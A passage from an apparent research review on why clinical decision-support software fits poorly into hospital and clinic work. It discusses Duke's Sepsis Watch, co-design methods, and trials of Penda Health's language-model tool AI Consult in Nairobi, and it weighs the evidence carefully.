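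At a 1% threshold, treating everyone has a higher net benefit than the alert (about 0.051 versus 0.047) because it misses nobody. Few hospitals would give every patient antibiotics, so the head of patient safety probably has a milder action in mind, such as a quick examination. A hospital needs to define "act" before asking anyone for a threshold.

Net benefit also assumes that somebody acts on every alert. If staff can answer only 100 of the 189 alerts and choose them at random, net benefit at *p* = 0.1 falls from 0.006 to 0.003, with late alerts counted as false. A hospital can make this correction because it knows how many alerts staff can handle, but it has no obvious way to enter the nurse's missing alert into the formula.

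### Which measure detects which mismatch

The invented alert had three kinds of mismatch: a requirement nobody discovered, a requirement the developers knew about but didn't implement, and a function that worked in testing but not on the ward. The table shows which of these each measure can detect.

| Measure | Mismatch it can detect | What it would find in the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real users on real tasks | All three, if researchers watch and ask questions | Doctors close pop-ups about patients already on treatment |
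| People on simplified tasks | Undiscovered requirements about the display | Doctors want to know how old each reading is |
| Computed metrics without people | None directly, only failures to meet a written specification | The model flags fewer cases than the hospital asked for |
| The map by Ehsan and colleagues | Undiscovered and unbuilt requirements | Nurses swap patients on a whiteboard that the software can't read |
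| Design-reality gap | Functions that the ward is likely to defeat | The design assumes that a doctor is free at night |
| SUS and NASA-TLX | Functions that are hard or tiring to use, without the reason | Doctors on nights report more frustration than doctors on days |
| The checklist by Brankovic and colleagues | Unmet requirements for explanations | The explanation highlights length of stay, which no one can change |
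| Silent trial | Functions that live data defeat | Night scores rely on readings up to two hours old |
| Usage logs | Signs of any of the three among people who receive the alert, but not which one | Doctors dismiss most alerts within seconds |
| Net benefit | Only mismatches that someone has translated into correct and false alerts | The benefit nearly disappears when late alerts don't count as correct |

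## Which design and rollout methods narrow the gap?

Gambetti and colleagues end their survey by proposing a four-phase protocol for developing a CDSS, but they report no project that has followed it from start to finish. There is evidence for some individual methods, but it is hard to combine. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of work published since 2010, could not pool its studies because their designs, outcomes and settings differed too much.

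### The four-phase protocol

The protocol begins with identifying stakeholders and their requirements. Gambetti and colleagues treat clinicians, developers and healthcare organisations as the core group, and would add regulators, insurers, policymakers and patients. The stakeholders then refine the goal for the use case. They agree on the clinical problem, the developers explain how the model works, and the whole group chooses criteria for judging the system, using the checklist by Brankovic and colleagues as a reference.

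In the third phase, the developers build prototypes, starting with rough versions that show the general structure. They then get clinicians' comments in studies of past cases and finish with a version that works much like the final product. The last phase is evaluation, which covers technical performance, clinicians' trust and workload, and matters such as accountability and bias. The team then alternates between building and evaluation, working toward targets it set in advance, such as a minimum usability score.

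In the invented hospital, the first phase would probably have shown that ward doctors do not want pop-ups about patients already on treatment. The protocol helps less with the nurses' request for their own alerts, which the developers already knew about. It also does not specify who decides when stakeholders cannot agree. The late night-time readings could go unnoticed through all four phases because the protocol does not include a silent trial on live data. It offers no guidance on training, staffing or upkeep after launch.

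The survey offers little support for the first phase, consulting clinicians before building a system, because its ratings don't suggest that this makes clinicians like the system more. Gambetti and colleagues name 11 of the 12 projects that included early consultation. Clinicians' perception of the system was positive in five of those 11 and neutral in six, compared with positive in 15 and neutral in five of the other 20 projects. With so few projects, the less favourable ratings after early consultation may be due to chance, or teams that consult clinicians early may also question them more closely afterwards.

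### Asking about problems before mentioning AI

A clinician who is asked what AI should do may think of what AI is already known for, which in dermatology is recognising skin cancer in pictures. Sengupta, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice*, tried to avoid this. They asked 377 dermatologists about the difficulties of their work, and only then about AI. The most common difficulty, which 61.3% selected, was getting patients to keep to their treatment over the long term. For some of the others, the researchers also asked whether dermatologists were satisfied with their current way of dealing with the problem:

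| Problem | Share who selected it | Share of these satisfied with their current method |
|---|---|---|
| Planning treatment in difficult cases | 57.0% | 75.3% |
| Uncertain diagnosis | 48.0% | 68.5% |
| Scoring the severity of eczema | 47.7% | 58.9% |
| Analysing images | 24.9% | 76.6% |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough idea of where respondents might welcome a new tool. About 74 respondents had trouble scoring eczema and were not satisfied with how they did it. For image analysis, the focus of much dermatology AI, the figure was about 22.

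Surveying dermatologists can uncover requirements that developers would otherwise miss, but nobody has yet built a tool from these answers to test whether dermatologists would use it. Only about 8% of the dermatologists who received the survey responded. They chose from a list drafted by other dermatologists and informatics specialists, so problems that the drafters overlooked could remain hidden.

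What people say they need may also differ from what they do. Half of the respondents already used AI, mostly general-purpose language models, and summarising research was one of the main uses. Yet only 24.9% had listed keeping up with research as a problem. They may have misjudged their own needs, or they may have used the tools that existed when there was no good tool for keeping patients on treatment. Sengupta and colleagues also asked about current methods, which makes it possible to partly check stated needs against practice. Many of those who found eczema scoring difficult estimated severity by eye or did not routinely score it. Some of them might welcome software that calculates the score, while others may feel no need for one.

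### What co-design changes

Co-design can change a system's underlying model as well as its interface. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, describe AICare, which they developed over six years with senior kidney specialists and obstetricians in China. The clinicians rejected a single risk score because it did not show how the illness had progressed. The developers therefore dropped the simpler models they had first considered and chose one that could track a patient's risk across irregularly spaced visits.

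At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses helped design Sepsis Watch, the early-warning system that sends its output to the hospital's rapid-response team. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first version of the application had a "snooze" function that hid a patient for 12 hours, while the second kept every patient visible. After launch, the nurses began using a paper template alongside the application. The developers took this as a sign that the application lacked some functions, so they allowed longer comments and marked treatments that a doctor had ordered but the patient had not yet received.

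These examples are good evidence that co-design uncovers requirements, including some that emerge only once a system is in use, but weak evidence that it increases use or improves care, because neither team compared its system with one designed without users. The rural pilot in New South Wales cannot provide that comparison, because its doctors and nurses used different tools.

A common objection is that co-design attracts enthusiasts, whose wishes may not be typical. At Duke, the doctors and nurses who had worked on the design promoted the system to their colleagues, and one of the nurses was its first user at launch. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports interviews with eight nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months later. Three of the nurses but only one of the doctors had helped develop the system. The nurses spoke well of its accuracy, while the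 doctors trusted it less. The doctors said it missed important cases and gave too much weight to blood cultures, so when they ordered one, they soon got a call about a patient they were already considering.

A team can also respond to the objection by continuing to interview people who took no part in the design. Because of what it learned, Duke stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. The doctors in the invented hospital wanted a similar change.

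Consulting senior clinicians may not be enough. Duke's clinical leaders gave a low priority to explaining why their sepsis system flagged a patient, because sepsis has many causes and its treatment is largely the same whatever the cause. Once the system was running, some emergency doctors asked the nurses why it had flagged a patient who did not look septic, and the nurses could not tell them.

### Helping at an earlier step

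Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose work Zhu and colleagues discuss, proposed that AI should help doctors with intermediate steps, such as forming hypotheses and gathering data, rather than give them a conclusion in the form of a risk score or recommendation. In the invented hospital, for example, the software might show which missing blood test would do most to settle whether a patient has sepsis. This could help with the mismatch where a function works in testing but gives doctors advice they cannot act on, such as an alert that comes before any symptoms.

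Zhang and colleagues built SepsisLab, a prototype that predicts sepsis and highlights the variables that matter most to the prediction. Gambetti and colleagues report that clinicians interviewed about it valued the explanations, but that the interviews also suggested the system would serve them better if it focused less on the final decision. These findings are a reason to try the approach, but opinions of a prototype cannot show whether it would change care.

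AICare has had a more informative test. The system shows a patient's risk over successive visits and lists the factors behind that risk. Clinicians can open each factor to see how it has changed. The system also compares the patient with others and gives a recommendation written by a language model. In the test, sixteen clinicians worked on cases both with AICare and under a baseline condition, in an order that varied between participants.

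The clinicians reported a lower mental workload (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018) when they used AICare. Their accuracy was about the same, and total time did not differ significantly. Senior clinicians explored the data more and took slightly longer, often to challenge the system's reasoning, while junior clinicians used the system to organise their own analysis.

If accuracy stays the same, a lower workload is still a benefit, but greater confidence is not clearly one. The experiment had only sixteen participants, too few to rule out a modest gain or loss in accuracy. It also cannot isolate the effect of helping at an earlier step, because AICare gives a recommendation as well as the information for reaching one.

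### Putting a nurse between the software and the doctor

Sepsis Watch relies on people for some tasks that software does badly. A rapid-response nurse monitors all the emergency patients on a tablet, where coloured cards show their risk. The team chose this over sending new alerts straight to the emergency doctors because earlier alerts at Duke had caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. The nurse checks the record of any patient who meets the criteria for sepsis or is at high risk of it, then phones the doctor. If the doctor decides to treat, the nurse follows up to make sure the patient receives each recommended item within three or six hours.

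Before launch, the team ran the system silently for three months and chose a threshold with the nurse's workload in mind. They agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk.

The nurses soon worked out when and how to call. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time. Some began with a detail from the patient's record to show that they had read it. A person can therefore meet requirements that developers know about but cannot easily build into software. For example, a nurse who learns that two colleagues have swapped patients can call the one who now has the patient in question.

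Even so, the first arrangement at Duke sent messages to the wrong person. The rapid-response nurse called a charge nurse, who was supposed to relay the message to the bedside nurse. The team later had the rapid-response nurse call the bedside nurse directly.

The doctors said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a call, but they also found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. Some nurses waited for more information to appear in the record before they called, which used up part of the warning time. Elish and Watkins found in *Repairing Innovation* that the nurses did most of the work needed to fit the system into the hospital, and that this work was often hidden and undervalued. To copy Sepsis Watch, a hospital therefore has to give nurses time for the calls as well as install the software.

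Duke reports large benefits. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* states that the hospital system doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of SEP-1, the official US set of sepsis treatments. Its *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) reports an 89% rise in compliance since 2018 and a 27% fall in the ratio of observed to expected deaths. Neither claim has a comparison group, so other improvements in sepsis care may account for part of the change.

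The compliance figures are also hard to interpret. From March to August 2018, before the launch, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. Because 51% cannot double, the claimed doubling must refer to another measure, apparently the one that Duke reports to Medicare. Better compliance also may not save lives. *Does the CMS sepsis management bundle lower mortality?* (epocrates, 2025) summarises a review of 17 observational studies. The review did not find robust evidence that SEP-1 reduces deaths.

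Duke also registered a study of the pilot, which BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists as completed in July 2019 with 32,003 participants. Sendak and colleagues explain that the team chose to compare patients before and after launch, partly because doctors in a randomised trial might have applied what they learned from one group of patients to the other. This comparison has the same weakness as Duke's other figures.

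*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, another before-and-after study, gives some support to the nurses' role. It covers a different sepsis model in two emergency departments. After the model's introduction, compliance with sepsis treatment rose by 5.0 percentage points and in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported notifying a doctor in about 55% of cases, and these patients received antibiotics sooner. But nurses may have called more often about patients who were obviously ill, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway. The evidence is therefore better for the combination of a model and a response team than for the nurse's own contribution.

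### Maintaining the system and moving it elsewhere

A CDSS needs maintenance because its fit can get worse after launch. In *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management*, Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2012) studied how two community hospitals and five groups of clinics in the United States maintained their decision support. The researchers chose these organisations largely for their good reputations, interviewed 82 people and spent 194 hours observing clinicians. A panel of 17 experts then turned the findings into recommendations.

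Much of the advice concerns routine work that doesn't come with the software. Hospitals should keep a catalogue of their alerts and rules, test new ones on users, decide early what to measure, and revise the alerts based on the results. They should also form a group with the authority to set priorities, and create formal jobs for people who can translate between clinicians and programmers. One site had switched its alerts off and planned to customise them and turn them back on one medical condition at a time.

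This kind of management mainly addresses functions that the setting stops from working, because it gives someone the job of noticing when an alert no longer works as intended. It can also reveal unmet requirements. But Ash and colleagues did not study organisations with poor decision support, which may have had catalogues and committees too. The recommendations therefore rest on the experience of well-regarded sites and expert judgement, rather than on a test of whether following them increases use. *The GUIDES checklist*, which lists 16 factors for the successful use of guideline-based decision support, has the same limitation. Its developers drew the factors from 71 papers, and an international panel thought the list would be useful.

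All this local work takes a lot of staff time. Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours, roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting the many students and trainees who helped. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the nurses, the emergency doctors and others. A small hospital may not have the staff to do this.

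Sendak and colleagues reply that the investment also paid for technical infrastructure that Duke now uses for other models. But the arrangements between staff are harder to reuse. When Duke launched version 2.0 at Duke Regional Hospital in June 2024, it drew up separate workflows for the emergency department and the wards, and set up a committee to oversee the launch. The new version can send warnings to a pager where that suits staff better than the application, and it sent 614 pages in the first 60 days. So the system transferred, but to a hospital under the same management and with help from the team that built it. For organisations without such a team, Duke coordinates a network that offers expert advice on adopting AI, mainly for community health centres and other under-resourced sites. The advice may help them avoid some mistakes, but they still have to find the staff.

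### When current practice is part of the problem

Fitting a system to the way people work can also preserve what they do badly. The nurses at Duke were careful to respect the doctors' authority, and one said of doctors who were not worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them". This deference probably made the doctors more willing to accept the calls, and a nurse looking at a screen often has good reason to defer to a doctor who has seen the patient. But if the doctor has missed a case of sepsis, it may also mean that nobody acts on the warning.

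Sepsis Watch did change some existing work, however. It gave the rapid-response nurses, who had previously had little contact with the emergency doctors, a new job that several enjoyed. Doctors who were lukewarm about its accuracy still said that it had made the department more alert to sepsis. The experts convened by Ash and colleagues likewise advised hospitals to adapt the product and the workflow to each other.

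A hospital cannot decide from users' preferences alone whether to change the software or doctors' habits. If many dermatologists judge eczema by eye, software that fits their habits would leave out the formal score. Whether it should leave the score out depends on whether patients get better treatment when their doctors use it, which a survey of what dermatologists find difficult cannot measure.

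## Do language-model assistants remove the gap?

Ackerman acknowledged that better technology might one day close the socio-technical gap. Language models are the most serious candidate so far, because they lack much of the rigidity he described. A doctor can type that a patient's pulse is fast because she has just climbed the stairs, and the model can take this into account even though nobody wrote a rule about stairs. The doctor can also mark a suspicion as unconfirmed, or ask the model to explain a conflicting recommendation. But advice can still arrive too late, or reach someone with no time to act on it. The fullest evidence on both points comes from a chain of clinics in Nairobi that has tried three kinds of decision support since 2019.

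### From rules to a language model

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's first system, which built decision trees for some common conditions into the EHR. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was also working on quality in other ways. The rules did little for conditions they didn't cover, and officers still had trouble taking histories, making diagnoses and planning treatment.

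In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult. An officer who wanted a second opinion clicked a button, chose what to ask about and received comments from a language model. Korom and colleagues put its use at about 60% of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports a lower figure, 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with use rising from 4% to 47% over that period. The 60% may come from a later month. The evaluation also points out that overconfident clinicians won't use a tool that comments only on request.

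Two reviews of this version's safety reached different results. Penda's own quality team checked 100 cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough information to judge. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, about eight of Penda's 99 cases should have included harmful advice, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The physicians may have applied a stricter standard, or the tool may have changed between the reviews. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. Yet in 62% of all the records, the officers changed nothing after reading the advice, which nearly always agreed with local guidelines.

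### When AI Consult interrupts

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. Whenever an officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medications, and moves on, the EHR sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that summarise clinical guidelines and describe Penda's clinics. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

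Much of the design work was about timing. Penda first tried checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda later added the green tick because, without it, officers waited in case a warning was coming. It chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since slower reasoning models might have given better advice, but only after the officer had moved on. When heavy use slowed the replies, engineers reworked the software until replies arrived in under three seconds on average.

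Penda also had to decide how strict the model should be. Early versions raised red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history that officers could have filled only by drastically changing their practice, so Penda told the model to be more lenient.

### The 2025 study

Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each of 15 clinics access to the new version. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025, with 57 officers in the AI group and 49 in a group for whom the software ran silently. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. Korom and colleagues counted either of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale as a clinically meaningful error.

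The table compares the main period, which began on 1 March, with the first month. The error rates are approximate and derived from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with it | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) | 17% |
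| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) | 4% |

These are useful reductions across a very wide range of illnesses, which the decision trees never covered. But the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult. They often disagreed about what counted as an error: agreement between pairs of physicians was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

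The physicians judged the visits from the notes alone, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model had also been checking the officers' notes.

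The software achieved little on its own in the first month. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, although only the AI group could see the alerts. Penda then appointed an enthusiastic officer at each clinic to help colleagues, offered coaching, and told officers how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month, so the improvement was not due to the coaching alone.

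Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 39% of patients had follow-up data.

Ten of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far these interests could have affected the result, but a more independent test was still desirable.

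### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

That test began at Penda four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

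The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failure was more common in the AI group before adjustment but less likely after it, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

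The trial could have detected a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest reduction. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Benefits that occur rarely are even harder to detect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi says AI Consult helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Only 33 patients in the trial died or went to hospital, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients.

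As in the first study, the notes improved. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. Physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. But officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in 28.4% of these cases. This time, Penda used no extra incentives to encourage officers to follow the advice.

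So the main obstacle at Penda was no longer bad advice. Still, the trial can't show that patients would have done better if officers had followed more of the advice. About 98% of patients without AI Consult avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement over two weeks.

### Finding information in the record

AI Consult looks for mistakes, but many clinicians mainly want help finding information. When Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, asked its physicians what they would use a language model for, they most often requested easier access to patient information, medical literature and internal procedures. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant the hospital then built into its EHR. For each question, the software gathers the patient's coded data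 and up to 20 internal documents, and the model writes an answer with links to its sources. The model runs on the hospital's own server.

In a one-month pilot, 18 of 28 physicians used the assistant daily and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then offered it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it:

| Purpose of the conversation | Share |
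|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 20.7% |
| Clinical decision support | 11.0% |
| Other | 5.0% |

Older decision support could do little with free text. With a language-model assistant, an emergency physician can get a summary of dozens of documents before seeing a patient. In one conversation from the pilot, a physician asked what might explain a patient's low oxygen level, and the model suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered.

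Many people used the assistant, but the average user held only 14 or 15 conversations in five months, or about three a month. Still, 532 people used it at least weekly. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time saved or effects on patients, because they first wanted to find out whether clinicians would use the assistant at all.

The evidence for DR. INFO, an assistant that answers medical questions with citations, is much thinner. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, asked 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal to use it for five working days. Participants rated it an average of 4.27 out of 5 for saving time and 4.16 for helping with decisions. Only 16 of the 29 completed the final questionnaire, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the answers were right. All the authors are affiliated with the company that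 makes DR. INFO. The assistant has no access to patients' records, so it can advise on a patient only if the physician describes the case.

### The model's score and the clinician's score

Language models often do better on written cases than the physicians who use them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through such cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

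Newer studies find clearer benefits for physicians, but a gap usually remains. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses both as a first and as a second opinion, but physicians with AI were not reliably better than AI alone. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians write treatment plans. Experts had listed what a good plan for each patient should contain. Physicians scored 53 out of 100 without help and 66 with the system, but the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it helped. Part of this difference may be due to the scoring, because physicians may not write down precautions they take for granted.

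The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* summarises a review of 106 experiments, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

A dermatology study helps explain where the model's advantage goes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions, then showed them a language model's answer with citations and let them change their minds. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

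| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with the model, which was right 87.5% of the time on its own. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have been right 94% of the time, since both were wrong in only 44 cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the general point that a second reader adds safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first.

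The physicians accepted the model's correct answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 where the model was wrong. The citations made them more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When physicians thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support.

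*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which the format of the model's advice made a large difference overall to physicians' accuracy. Neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy significantly.

These scores do not justify leaving the physician out, because in every test somebody had already examined the patient, decided what was relevant and written it down. A model that scores 87.5% on finished descriptions may do worse with the notes of a hurried officer who never listened to the baby's heart. The comparison does show that a model's score is a poor predictor of how well its users will perform, even when the model is better than they are.

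### Nuance and ambiguity

Language models ease the inflexibility of software more than they ease the gap's other causes. They can use a half-formed suspicion or an exception that no programmer foresaw, so Ackerman's claim that nobody knows how to build software this flexible is no longer true of written text.

The remaining failures are of two kinds. In one, the model has the fact that justifies an exception and still raises an alert. One Penda officer complained of red alerts for prescribing injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". The model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably make this mistake less often.

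The other kind comes from what people leave unsaid. In Brussels, a physician asked about "the treating ophthalmologist", meaning the outside specialist who had referred the patient, and the model misunderstood. A colleague would probably have known. The hospital can explain such a phrase in the model's instructions once someone notices the problem, but no model can use an arrangement that exists only on a whiteboard or in a corridor conversation. In the invented hospital, a language model could redirect the sepsis alert after two nurses swapped patients, but only if one of them typed a sentence about it, which is much less work than filling in a form.

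### Timing and capacity

Language models don't remove the problem of timing, and fluent advice can make it worse because it takes time to read. AI Consult worked only after Penda had found the right moment to interrupt, and even then officers had to adapt. Some usually wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the warnings came too late. Penda coached them to type during the visit instead. Typing during the visit may be better practice anyway, but it also means that people changed their routines to suit the machine, as Ackerman's critics predicted.

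In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. For an officer with 30 patients, that would add about an hour and 40 minutes to the day. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. One possible reason is that nobody in the later trial was pressing officers to act on the alerts. If so, the extra minutes in the 2025 study were spent following the advice. A better model could reduce that time by raising fewer unnecessary alerts, but the clinic would still have the same number of staff. SHAKED, the language-model system for emergency doctors, also gave good advice, but doctors used it less as their shifts went on.

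### Accountability and conflicting interests

Penda and the Brussels hospital both leave every decision to the clinician. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that official guidance calls for this kind of human oversight but rarely explains where to place it or how to tell whether it works. Users at the Brussels hospital could rate each answer, but in routine use they rated fewer than 1%, so most errors would go unreported. The hospital declared its assistant a medical device under EU rules, while Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

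A more accurate model can make the question of responsibility more pressing. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit to an officer without access to AI Consult. The software, running silently, had recorded several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after the model had recommended oxygen, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the officer had seen the alert. A clinic that stores such warnings still has to decide who is responsible for acting on them.

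A language model also can't settle what counts as good care when people want different things. Penda's managers wrote the criteria for a red alert and then compared officers by how many red alerts each left unresolved. Patients may judge a visit by other criteria. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that some patients wanted medicines they didn't need. An officer who follows the model's advice to withhold an antibiotic may therefore lose the patient to a clinic that will prescribe it.
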